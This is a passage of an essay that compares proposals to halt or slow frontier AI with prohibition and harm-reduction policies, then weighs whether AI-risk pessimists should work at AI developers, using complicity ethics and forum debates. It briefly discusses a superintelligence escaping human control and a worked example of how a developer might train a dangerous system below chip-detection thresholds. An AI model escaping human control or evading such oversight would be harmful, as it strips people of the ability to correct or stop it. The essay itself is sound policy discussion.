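
In *Patient Teenagers?* (2009), Rosenbaum dealt with this problem by matching. She began with 3,440 teenagers aged 15 or older who had not had sex or taken a pledge as of 1995. A year later, 289 of them said they had pledged. She compared them with 645 who had not pledged but had been similar in 1995 on more than 100 measures, including religion and attitudes to sex and birth control.

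Five years after the pledge, 82% of the pledgers said they had never taken one. About 73% of all pledgers had had sex, compared with 76% of the matched group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But among unmarried people who had had sex, only 24% of pledgers had always used condoms in the past year, compared with 34% of non-pledgers. Urine tests for three sexually transmitted infections found no significant difference between the groups.

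Matching can't remove unmeasured differences. But the two groups held similar views on birth control before the pledge, so an existing dislike of condoms probably doesn't explain the gap.

RAND's *Virginity Pledges Work for Some Teens* (2009) defends the pledge using a shorter study. After three years, when the participants were 15 to 20, 42% of pledgers were still virgins, compared with 33% of similar teenagers who had not pledged. The two studies could both be right if a pledge delays sex for a few years and then has no further effect. RAND thinks even that delay would be good for health, and recommends offering pledges together with lessons on contraception.

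According to Rosenbaum, the federal government counted a programme as successful if it got many people to pledge abstinence, whatever they did afterwards. This measure could improve without any change in behaviour, much as tar readings fell while smokers inhaled about as much as before.

### An abstinence course that worked

Jemmott, Jemmott and Fong (2010) found a better result in *Efficacy of a Theory-Based Abstinence-Only Intervention over 24 Months*. They randomly assigned 662 African American pupils, aged 10 to 15, to one of five short courses. One encouraged abstinence, one taught safer sex and two combined both. The fifth, on general health, was the comparison. Among pupils who had not had sex before the study, 33% of those who took the abstinence course had sex within two years, compared with 49% of those who took the health course.

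This course differed from the ones the federal government funded. According to NIMH's *Teaching Teens About Abstinence May Delay Sexual Activity, Reduce Risk Behaviors*, it focused on health and future goals and avoided moral judgements. The researchers told instructors not to discredit condoms, and to correct pupils who thought condoms don't work. None of the five courses significantly changed how consistently pupils used condoms.

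The trial also doesn't show that leaving out contraception helps. *Abstinence-Only Education and Teen Pregnancy Rates* compares the raw numbers after two years, when 64 of the 95 pupils in the abstinence course (67%) had still not had sex, compared with 57 of the 97 (59%) in the combined course of the same length. This gap could well be due to chance. The combined courses did reduce the share of pupils with several partners, from 14% to about 9%.

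Teaching teenagers about protection does not seem to make them have more sex. The Institute of Medicine cites a review in which none of the 11 studies that looked for a significant increase found one. But offering protection doesn't always help much. When schools in Seattle gave out condoms, pupils took many of them, but condom use did not rise, perhaps because they would have got them elsewhere. Withholding protection probably does the most harm when people have no other source.

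### What Prohibition did to drinking

From January 1920 to December 1933, the US Constitution banned making, transporting and selling alcoholic drinks, but not drinking them. People could keep alcohol at home for themselves and their guests.

The historian Blocker (2006), in *Did prohibition really work?*, argues that Prohibition reduced drinking and kept its political support until the Great Depression, although most people now remember it as a complete failure. According to the full article, reprinted as Skeptic's *Did Prohibition Really Work?*, the United States had 1,300 breweries making full-strength beer in 1916 and none ten years later. The number of legal retailers fell by 90%.

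Nobody kept sales records for illegal alcohol, so researchers have to estimate how much people drank. Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, used statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime. They estimate that drinking fell at first to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose over the next several years to between 60% and 70% of that level.

Tax records from after the ban also suggest that Prohibition reduced drinking. Annual consumption peaked at 2.6 gallons of pure alcohol per person of drinking age before Prohibition and was 1.2 gallons just after repeal. It did not pass the earlier peak until the early 1970s. The Depression accounts for some of the drop, because many people had little money for drink in 1934.

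Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, was later more sceptical. He found that the ban had only a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it, possibly because forbidding alcohol made it more attractive. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, estimate that constitutional Prohibition reduced deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking can cause, by about 10% to 20%. Cirrhosis deaths had been falling before 1920, so some of the decline had other causes.

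A reduction of 10% to 20% is a real gain for public health. But it is small for a policy that destroyed a legal industry, and it came with more organised crime and crowded courts.

### Poisoned alcohol

Bootleggers also made alcohol more dangerous. *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2020) describes how bootleggers redistilled industrial alcohol and sold it as drink. In the mid-1920s the federal government responded by requiring manufacturers of industrial alcohol to add large amounts of methanol, a poison that redistilling hardly removes.

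Earlier estimates of deaths from poisoned alcohol range from 1,600 to 11,700 a year. Jacks and colleagues compared cities that allowed alcohol sales again at different times after 1933. Legal sales were associated with an 11.6% decline in the rate of deaths from accidents other than car crashes, or 3,277 fewer deaths a year in cities. These accidents include poisonings, falls and drownings, but legal alcohol was unlikely to have prevented falls or drownings, so the economists attribute the decline to safer drink.

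In an earlier study, the same economists found that repeal also raised infant deaths, by 2.4 per 1,000 births in counties that allowed alcohol again. They conclude that repeal probably did more harm than good to public health in the short term, even though it ended most of the poisoning.

In the total-harm formula, Prohibition lowered the amount people drank and raised the harm per drink. If people drank 60% to 70% as much as before, harm per drink would have had to rise by 43% to 67% to cancel the benefit. The added methanol raised it towards that level, but the government could have banned the sale of alcohol without making illegal alcohol more poisonous.

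A country where alcohol is legal can keep treating people who drink too much. Blocker notes that by the time of Prohibition the asylums for alcoholics had closed and the self-help societies had faded away. Drinkers could still find alcohol if they wanted it badly enough, but they had few places to go for help with stopping. Alcoholics Anonymous began in 1935, after repeal.

### Why Prohibition ended

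Blocker calls enforcement the law's weak point. The federal government and the states shared responsibility for it, which allowed many states to do very little. Voters tolerated this for years, and in 1928 they elected Herbert Hoover, who supported the ban.

The Depression changed people's minds about Prohibition because governments needed money. In 1914, the federal government had collected 35% of its revenue from brewing and distilling. Supporters of repeal promised jobs and tax income, and the states had ratified it by the end of 1933.

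A milder law might have lasted. Blocker thinks a ban that exempted some drinks might have met the economic demands of 1933 while still controlling the most dangerous uses of alcohol. *What Are the Policy Lessons of National Alcohol Prohibition* argues from later experience that partial prohibitions can bring substantial health benefits at an acceptable cost, without heavy enforcement.

### Leaded petrol and asbestos

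Some bans have almost eliminated a product. Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s to stop engines knocking. The United States started to phase it out in the 1970s, partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, and banned it in fuel for road vehicles from 1996. In 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars.

Drivers wanted an engine that ran smoothly, and refiners could provide that without lead for slightly more money. Only a few companies made the lead additive. Refineries are too big to hide, and an inspector can test petrol at the pump. Small propeller planes are the main exception. Many still burn leaded fuel because regulators and airports have been slow to adopt a substitute that suits their engines.

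In 1989 the US Environmental Protection Agency banned most products containing asbestos, but a court overturned most of the ban two years later. American use collapsed anyway, as victims sued manufacturers and builders turned to other materials. Britain banned the last permitted type in 1999, and the United States banned it in 2024. Russia and several other countries still mine asbestos.

The historian Ian Tyrrell, whom Blocker quotes, recommends judging each drug by how people produce it, how easily they can hide it, what it is worth to illegal traders and how it affects users and society. The frontier AI column in the table applies a similar list, and its entries are inferences.

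| | Alcohol | Leaded petrol | Asbestos | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Anyone with sugar and yeast | A few additive makers, and large refineries | Large mines and factories | A few developers, using chips from a few manufacturers |
| Substitutes | Few legal ones with the same effect | Unleaded petrol | Other fibres and building materials | Existing models for many customers, nothing for a developer that wants to lead |
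| Detection | Hard, since a still fits in a cellar | Easy, with a fuel test | Fairly easy, with a laboratory test | Easy for huge data centres, hard for small projects |
| Demand | Strong | Weak, since drivers did not care about lead | Weak once substitutes were available | Strong among companies and governments |

### How hard it would be to ban frontier AI

Frontier AI, like leaded petrol, is harder to produce in secret than alcohol, which people can brew in a cellar. Training the most capable models takes large numbers of specialised chips, which only advanced factories can make. A government could register the chips and inspect the data centres, which use too much electricity to hide easily.

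Demand is a much bigger obstacle. A company that stops developing more capable models may lose its customers, and a government may fear losing a war. But some of this demand depends on what rivals do. A developer wants a better model partly because its rivals will soon have one, whereas a drinker wants a drink whether or not the neighbours have one. If everyone had to stop together, no one would fall behind, so the pressure to continue would be weaker. It wouldn't disappear, because people also want cheaper work and new medicines.

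National rivalry makes it hard to stop everyone at once. Britain's asbestos ban protects people in British buildings even though Russia still mines it, but a British ban on frontier AI would not protect anyone in Britain from a superintelligence built in America or China. A halt would need at least America and China, and each would worry that the other was cheating. They might also share enforcement as badly as the federal government and the states did under Prohibition in the 1920s.

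Open models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, and no government can recall the copies people have downloaded. Those copies matter less if, as most pessimists believe, today's models are not the main danger. But people could keep improving the copies with whatever chips they had.

A hypothetical example shows how much time a ban might gain. A dangerous system takes 100,000 chips to train today, and inspectors can reliably find any project that uses more than 1,000. Each year, better methods halve the number of chips needed. After six years a developer would still need about 1,560 chips, but after seven it would need only about 780 and could work undetected. If the halt also slowed research, so that each halving took two years, the ban would hold for about 13 years.

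An alcohol ban that some people evade still prevents some deaths, because each drink avoided reduces harm a little. A frontier AI ban that some developers evade would mostly delay the risk of catastrophe, since one hidden project could be enough to cause one. The ban would still be worthwhile if researchers used the extra years well.

The technology therefore looks easier to police than alcohol, at least for now, but restricting it looks politically harder than phasing out leaded petrol was. That phase-out took about half a century worldwide, even though it cost drivers very little.

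### Where restraint stands

Calls for restraint in 2026 have mostly been about pace. An open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared in July. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked for cooperation between countries and coordination across the industry. Anthropic could admit outside evaluators, as it promised to do, without waiting for anyone else.

Slowing AI development, rather than halting it, would resemble a higher alcohol tax or shorter opening hours, which reduce drinking without closing the breweries. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic after the summer's break-ins were temporary, and the White House Accord is voluntary.

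In late September, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI, which the Trump administration calls superintelligence (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe a forum for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither the forum nor the channel limits what anyone may build.

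On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The next step was a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, planned for the following week in Shenzhen. Bessent also said the two countries would keep competing. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

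These plans are closer to harm reduction than to prohibition because they assume development will continue. They could still help with a later halt, since two governments that already test models in similar ways and warn each other about accidents would have less to negotiate if they decided to set a limit.

### Refusing to help a supplier

People who shun AI companies have a good reply to the comparison with abstinence-only teaching. A researcher who turns down a job at OpenAI withholds work from the company that creates the risk, whereas a school that won't discuss condoms withholds protection from the teenagers who face it. The researcher is more like a chemist who refuses to help Philip Morris design a filter, and nobody would accuse that chemist of abstinence-only thinking.

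The reply is weaker when protection can only reach people through the supplier. Drivers can't easily build their own air bags, so an engineer who opposes cars and refuses to work on air bags may leave drivers less safe. Similarly, the public can't change how Anthropic trains Claude. If only a few people know how to develop a training method that would prevent deaths, their refusal to work on it leaves the public less safe. Their refusal matters much less if the company can easily hire someone else, just as a refusal to supply condoms would matter less to a pupil in Seattle who could get them elsewhere.

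People who refuse to work for developers can still do plenty of protective work. A pessimist can test models independently, help hospitals secure their computers or improve defences against engineered diseases. Doing this while campaigning for a halt is not an abstinence-only policy, though urging everyone to give up all safety work comes much closer to one.

The programmes in the Mathematica trial left more teenagers believing that condoms never prevent sexually transmitted diseases. A pessimist who tells lawmakers that all AI safety measures are worthless could mislead them in the same way, because some measures, such as protecting model weights, may prevent harm. But a pessimist can fairly say that current methods are unlikely to control a superintelligence. Researchers had good evidence that condoms work, but they have no comparable evidence about controlling a system that nobody has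 built.

Abstinence programmes also failed because urging people to abstain mostly didn't change their behaviour. Urging researchers to stay away from AI companies could fail for the same reason. Promises are a poor measure of success. Most of the pledgers in Rosenbaum's study later denied having pledged, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause after less than three years. A campaign for a halt would learn more from counting cancelled training runs and new laws than signatures.

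### Doing both

Public health policy can usually restrict a product and protect its users at the same time. Many countries tax cigarettes, ban cigarette advertising and pay for treatment to help smokers quit. Connecticut supported New Haven's needle exchange while heroin remained illegal. The Institute of Medicine says harm reduction can complement abstinence, and Jemmott's combined courses taught pupils about both.

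Safety work and a halt to AI development could make each other more valuable, since a halt would give researchers more time, but the two compete for people.

In a simple example, 100 people can each do safety research or campaign for a halt. Without campaigning, five years remain before AI becomes dangerous, and each campaigner adds a tenth of a year. The total research completed is the number of researchers multiplied by the years available.

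| Researchers | Campaigners | Years available | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 5 | 500 |
| 75 | 25 | 7.5 | 562.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| 25 | 75 | 12.5 | 312.5 |

The best split is 75 researchers and 25 campaigners. If each campaigner added less than about 18 days, all 100 people should do research. If each researcher also sped up AI development enough to bring the danger a week closer, the best number of researchers would fall to about 63.

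The numbers are invented, and real people are not interchangeable, since a good engineer may be a poor campaigner. The example also treats all safety research as equally useful. Someone who thinks most current research would not help with superintelligence should put more people into campaigning, provided the campaign has a realistic chance of gaining time and someone is doing research that would benefit from that time.

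Safety work can also interfere with a halt by reassuring the people who would have to impose one. Needle exchange carried less of this danger, because few people thought clean needles had made heroin safe. Researchers can reduce the danger by saying publicly which risks their work does not address. Someone who improves a model's defences against hackers, for example, can tell legislators that they would do nothing to stop the model from pursuing the wrong goals.

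## Consent, complicity and taking part

Needle exchange prevented HIV infections, but some opponents would have rejected it however many it prevented. They objected that giving someone a needle condones drug use and makes the giver complicit, or partly to blame for it. Critics can object to safety work for frontier developers on the same grounds, even if that work makes AI less dangerous.

### Whether helping means condoning

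In 2000 George W. Bush, then running for president, dismissed needle exchange as "nothing but abdication" and said children deserved a clear message about right and wrong choices. In *The Ethics of Harm Reduction* (2008), the philosopher John Kleinig takes such objections seriously. Some supporters of harm reduction try to avoid them by claiming that their policies are morally neutral. Kleinig replies that anyone who promotes clean needles thinks preventing disease is good, and has judged that disease matters more than any harm the policy might do. He thinks supporters should defend that judgement openly. He argues that many American campaigns for needle exchange failed because supporters treated the question as scientific while opponents treated it as moral.

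Kleinig also describes people who help without approving, mostly conservative Christians who would normally oppose harm reduction. In the Snowflakes programme, volunteers "adopt" embryos left over from fertility treatment and have them implanted. Many volunteers object to the treatment itself but think adopting the embryos is better than destroying them. It would be strange to accuse these volunteers of condoning the fertility clinics.

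A safety researcher can similarly believe that nobody should build superintelligence. This belief is harder to make clear from inside a company trying to build it, because outsiders may take the researcher's presence as approval. Recommending such jobs can also look like approval. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation for people who want to do good, lists jobs at AI companies. In the discussion below *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a reader asked whether these listings make the companies look good.

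### Judging a contribution to wrongdoing

People can also contribute to a wrong that they openly condemn. *An ethical defense of safer supply* (Krieger, 2026) discusses a test for three kinds of complicity. Enabling a harm means supplying a key ingredient, facilitating it means making it more likely, and condoning it means endorsing it. The philosophers Timothy Kirschenheiter and John Corvino used this test to defend needle exchange, arguing that clean needles aren't a key ingredient in the harms of drug use because those harms would happen anyway.

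Krieger disagrees. If Red sells Pat a gun and Pat commits a murder with it, Red is complicit even if Pat could have bought a gun elsewhere. By the same reasoning, when someone overdoses using a needle from an exchange, the staff have supplied a key ingredient. Krieger thinks the staff bear some responsibility for the overdose, but are complicit in wrongdoing only if the drug use was wrong. On this view, an AI safety researcher who says "they would build it anyway" has not yet answered the charge of complicity.

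Chiara Lepora, who worked for the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin offer a more detailed test in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). Their précis of the book, published under the same title in 2017, defines complicity as a secondary contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. A member of a gang that plans and carries out a robbery together is therefore more than complicit and shares full responsibility. Someone whose involvement has no causal effect, such as a person who pardons a crime long afterwards, may not be complicit.

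*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* sets out the criteria they use to judge how much blame a helper deserves.

| Factor | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Badness | How wrong the main act is |
| Responsibility | Whether the helper acts voluntarily, knows they are contributing and knows the act is wrong |
| Contribution | How essential the help is, how close it comes to the harm, whether anyone can reverse it, when it happens, and whether the helper shapes the plan or just follows it |
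| Shared purpose | How far the helper wants what the wrongdoer wants |

The factors combine in a formula:

Blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to a robbery but has no choice, and so bears no responsibility or blame. Someone who acts freely can be to blame even without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose.

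Nobody can measure these factors precisely, but invented scores show why the formula is uncomfortable for alignment pessimists. Suppose two people act freely and knowingly, and neither shares the wrongdoer's purpose. One makes 50% of the total contribution to a wrong with a badness of 10, which gives a score of 5. The other makes 1% of the total contribution to a wrong with a badness of 10,000, which gives a score of 100. If causing human extinction is far worse than almost any other wrong, even a small contribution to it matters a great deal.

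The formula also makes replaceability a matter of degree. Lepora and Goodin call help essential if the wrong could not have happened without it in any similar situation. A researcher the company could easily replace makes a less essential contribution and is less to blame, but is not automatically innocent.

The formula leaves out any good that the help does. Lepora and Goodin consider that good separately, and accept that contributing to a wrong can be the lesser evil, as when supplying a warlord is the only way to feed starving people. They insist that the contribution is still an evil, and that good intentions don't make it innocent.

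Philippe Calain's *Response to 'On Complicity and Compromise'* (2017) notes that the 1994 Rwandan refugee crisis is one of the two main cases in the book it responds to. Aid agencies fed refugees in camps where people responsible for the genocide held power. Some agencies stayed, while the French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left. *The Protection of Civilians and ethics of humanitarian governance* observes that people in such disputes often disagree about what the alternatives are and what would happen if nobody helped. Much of the argument about working for AI companies is about the same two questions.

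### Who accepts the risk

People can be complicit only in something wrong, and whether frontier AI development is wrong depends partly on consent. People who inject heroin bear much of the risk and come to a needle exchange voluntarily. Their consent is imperfect, because addiction limits choice and a sexual partner may catch HIV, but in Rotterdam it was drug users who demanded clean needles. AI developers, by contrast, impose the risk of catastrophe on everyone, including people who never use AI and people who have asked them to stop.

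Second-hand smoke falls between these cases. The smoker has chosen to smoke, but a waiter breathes the smoke because he needs the job. Kleinig describes how New York first asked restaurant customers not to smoke, then required separate smoking areas, and finally banned smoking in restaurants. The city tightened its rules as the argument moved from the comfort of other diners to the health of both diners and staff, who had less choice about being there. Kleinig is generally reluctant to force adults to protect themselves, but he thinks danger to bystanders can sometimes justify compulsion.

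A filter that removed half the smoke would have helped the waiter, but he still would not have consented to breathing the rest. Similarly, safety work that halved the chance of an AI catastrophe would leave everyone exposed to a risk they had not accepted. New York could send smokers outside, where they could keep smoking without harming the waiter. Some AI risks can also be confined to people who accept them. A hospital, for example, could let patients refuse AI diagnosis. But nobody could opt out of the danger from a superintelligence that escaped human control, so the only equivalent of a smoke-free restaurant would be a world without such a system.

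The lack of consent is an argument for more protection, so by itself it doesn't count against safety work. The waiter has no complaint against an engineer who improves the ventilation, unless the restaurant installed fans to avoid a smoking ban and the engineer told the city they were good enough.

Developers can reply that societies allow many risks without asking each person, such as the risk that aeroplanes pose to people on the ground. But governments license aircraft and set the safety standards, which gives those people some say through their representatives. The reply would be stronger if governments also decided how much risk AI developers could impose, but at present the developers largely decide that themselves.

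### Whom the helper serves and who pays

Safety work can serve the user, the bystander or the producer. As the table shows, the group that benefits most may not be the one that funds and directs the work. The table's entries for AI are inferences.

| Helper | Who benefits most directly | Who pays and directs |
|---|---|---|
| Needle exchange worker | User | A charity or public health service |
| Engineer who ventilates a restaurant | Bystander | The restaurant |
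| Chemist who designs a cigarette filter | Producer | The producer |
| Safety researcher at an AI developer | Varies with the project | The producer |
| Independent AI tester | Public | A government or donors, though the developer often controls access |

A funder that makes no profit from the harmful activity can still narrow the work. Kleinig gives the example of a 2002 report for the Australian government that justified needle exchange by the money it saved on treating HIV and hepatitis C. According to Kleinig, the government funded exchanges only as far as they reduced these costs, and neglected other services that clients needed. He still thinks such exchanges are justified, but that the justification is weaker than it could be.

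An AI developer likewise has more reason to fund work on harms that cost it money than to fund research that might show it should not build its next model.

Helpers can also change through contact with the people they depend on. San Francisco's needle exchange began as an illegal protest by what one account calls "a group of pagan, hippie anarchists". *Harm reduction as anarchist practice* reports that the group's uneasy relationship with the city authorities slowly eroded its original principles. A researcher who depends on a developer for salary, computers and access to models is under at least as much pressure to adapt.

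One way to escape this problem is to serve someone else. Prospect's *Want to stop harmful tech?* (2023), which explicitly contrasts harm reduction with refusal in AI, describes the work of Chelsea Barabas, then a doctoral student at MIT. Her team wanted to improve algorithms that recommend whether to release defendants before trial. Community organisers persuaded her that better algorithms could help perpetuate an unjust system, so the team instead built a tool that estimated the risk of a judge unlawfully detaining someone.

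The article also describes how in 2020, after a campaign that began in 2003, the American Institute of Architects banned its members from designing spaces for executions or prolonged solitary confinement. An obvious objection was that less humane designers would take over the work. This objection is weaker against a professional ban than against one architect's refusal, because a ban removes many of the possible replacements. AI researchers have no comparable governing body that could impose such a ban.

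### Arguments against joining a developer

In an essay for software engineers who ask whether they should work at a frontier developer, Joe Rogero says his answer is always no. He argues that these companies mainly produce research that brings superhuman AI closer, and that none is on track to make it safe. In his view, most of their safety work enables or excuses further development without solving the hard problems. He credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with some valuable research, but thinks one more researcher would do little to improve the odds.

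Rogero then answers the usual reasons for joining. People who hope to steer a company from inside would have to reach a position of influence, keep their own views, oppose the company's financial incentives and survive the backlash. He notes that many safety-focused staff have already left OpenAI. People who plan to blow the whistle may find that only senior staff see the important information. They will probably get only one chance, and the danger may never be clear enough to convince outsiders. Others want to learn useful skills, but he thinks anyone good enough to get hired can already do good research elsewhere.

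He also examines the argument that someone worse would otherwise take the job. It assumes that the applicant would be no better than the replacement at making AI more capable, but noticeably better at making it safe. These assumptions can both be true of someone who does pure safety work, but they are less likely to both be true when the same work makes AI safer and more capable, as critics say human-feedback training does.

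Remmelt Ellen, who wrote *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, gives four reasons against safety jobs at these companies:

- Engineers make models larger and connect them to more things faster than safety researchers can invent general ways to contain them.
- Alignment methods can make AI easier to sell, and research on dangerous abilities can give other people ideas for building them.
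- Competition changes companies, and managers can move safety staff to commercial work. Long hours among well-paid colleagues can also distort a researcher's judgement.
- Looking serious about safety helps companies recruit idealists, lobby politicians and attract customers.

### Replies to Ellen

One commenter argued that the problems with containment and competition make the jobs less worthwhile but can't easily make them harmful. If nobody can contain the models, safety research wastes time but doesn't thereby increase the danger. Ellen accepted this about containment, leaving aside what else the researcher could have done. Helping companies sell AI and look responsible could in principle make the work harmful. But then the world would be better off if AI companies invested less in safety, which the commenter found hard to believe without much stronger arguments.

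Ellen's answer distinguishes how safe a system is from how safe people think it is. If a safety team increases perceived safety much more than actual safety, governments and customers may let the company continue for longer. Under the break-even rule for risk compensation, a team that cuts danger by 2% does more harm than good if the reassurance increases development by more than about 2%. The conclusion is therefore less odd than it sounds, although Ellen has no measurement of either effect.

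The commenter doubted that outsiders can tell a good safety team from a mediocre one. If they can't, withdrawing the best researchers would make the company's models more dangerous without hurting its reputation. Ellen called this a fair argument. It is a strong reply to the claim that each researcher should refuse, but it is weaker against collective refusal, because outsiders would notice if most of the field publicly declined to work for developers. Ellen wanted 80,000 Hours and similar organisations to make that kind of public break.

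80,000 Hours disagreed. It removed one job that Ellen had questioned, but said that working at a developer could be the best step for some of its readers, even in a role unrelated to safety. Others defended these jobs because they give people access to the most advanced models and influence on colleagues. One argued that executives can easily dismiss a safety researcher's worries about catastrophe, but will find it harder to dismiss the same worries from an engineer who builds the models. That is plausible, but the engineer also makes the models more capable, so needs much more influence than a safety researcher to justify taking the job.

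### Tobacco employees and AI employees

In another forum discussion, Drake Thomas, who works on making models more capable at Anthropic, objected to calling AI employees evil. He argued that working in AI requires less of a moral failing than working for a tobacco company, even though AI could do much more damage. He said that most AI staff don't believe their work will cause the harm their critics expect. Thomas thinks his own job reduces the risk of human extinction, but puts the chance that it is a horrible mistake at about 25%.

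Geoffrey Miller called this special pleading by an industry insider. He replied that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year and that superintelligence could kill about 8 billion. On those figures, a 1 in 1,000 chance of superintelligence killing everyone carries the same expected death toll as a year of tobacco use. Miller thought AI staff feel morally superior mainly because society has stigmatised tobacco for decades and has not yet stigmatised AI. He added that most AI staff have heard the arguments about extinction, and that their own chief executives acknowledge the danger.

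Thomas agreed that a typical AI job has worse expected consequences than a job at a tobacco company, and that someone with Miller's beliefs would show worse character by taking the AI job. But he didn't think it made sense to judge people's character by consequences they don't expect. Another participant objected that ignorance doesn't remove responsibility, and said that someone who works hard for a company that turns out to be a scam should help the victims. Thomas conceded that people at major AI companies could reasonably be accused of negligence or wilful ignorance.

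In Lepora and Goodin's terms, Thomas and Miller largely agree about badness but disagree about responsibility. Responsibility depends on what the helper knows. Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024) apply this test to fertility doctors in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, and they count culpable ignorance as well as knowledge. An employee who has never examined the arguments about extinction is therefore in a weaker position than one who has studied them and honestly disagrees.

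Alignment pessimists can't use Thomas's defence, because they already expect the company's work to end in catastrophe. They can justify joining only as a lesser evil. They would need good reason to think that their own work removes more danger than it adds, and that they couldn't do as much good elsewhere.

### The PauseCon dispute

According to *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, PauseAI US "cautiously" supports some technical safety work, even though it wants an international treaty to stop frontier AI development. At PauseCon, its 2026 conference in Washington, the group told volunteers that it does not work with AI companies because work inside them is too vulnerable to industry capture.

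A commenter called that caution insane, arguing that aligning AI matters so much that people should pursue any research that might achieve it, even if it might also make AI more capable. Withdrawing from research can slow development only slightly, because many others see no danger and computing keeps getting cheaper. Only an international agreement could bring about a pause.

*Reflections on PauseCon 2026* replied that many kinds of alignment research, including much of interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), are worth trying even though most will probably fail. But it objected to work that people label as safety when it does little for alignment, such as training a model to avoid political topics. It most opposed automating AI research, because that would make AI more capable much faster while doing little to align it.

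The commenter answered that such projects are bad alignment research, whether or not they advance capabilities. Both sides would therefore judge research by its content, although they would disagree about which research is acceptable. Whether research is worth doing is also a separate question from where to do it, though people often treat the two as one. A pessimist can support interpretability and still refuse to do it at a company that controls the models, the computers and the publication of the results.

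### Helping and dissenting at once

A safety researcher who works for an AI developer and campaigns for a halt is in a more awkward position than the ACT UP volunteers who openly broke the law to hand out needles in Philadelphia. The researcher is campaigning to stop their employer's main business, whereas the volunteers were not paid by the officials they criticised and did not rely on drug dealers for needles.

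Stanbury and colleagues argue that people who are complicit have a duty to respond. In their main example, a doctor works at a fertility clinic that encourages the routine use of expensive extra treatments with little evidence behind them. The doctor did not create the policy, but the clinic needs doctors to carry it out. The doctor could respond adequately by challenging the policy, playing a smaller part in it, or explaining openly why they take part while raising concerns as best they can, but token gestures are not enough. The response also helps determine whether the doctor is to blame overall. Even doctors who don't use the treatments themselves may have a duty to speak up, because silence would be acquiescence.

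Thomas's example shows that an employee of an AI company can speak fairly freely. He said in public that his job at Anthropic might be immensely harmful, and that similar work at other AI companies is probably quite bad for the world. But he still thinks working at Anthropic is right on balance, so his example doesn't show how the company would treat an employee who campaigned to close it. Rogero warns that contracts may stop staff from sharing important safety findings outside the company, and that a company forbidden to fire whistleblowers could still move them away from sensitive research.

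Independent researchers have more freedom to dissent. They can protect that freedom by taking money from several sources and by working on models that anyone can download. A government could help by giving qualified testers a legal right to access other models, so that they would not need a developer's goodwill.

Pessimists who join a developer can guard against gradually giving up their principles. Before starting, they could find out what the contract allows them to say and publish. They could also write down what would make them leave, such as an order to stop safety work or a false public claim about their results, and give a copy to someone outside the company who would hold them to it.
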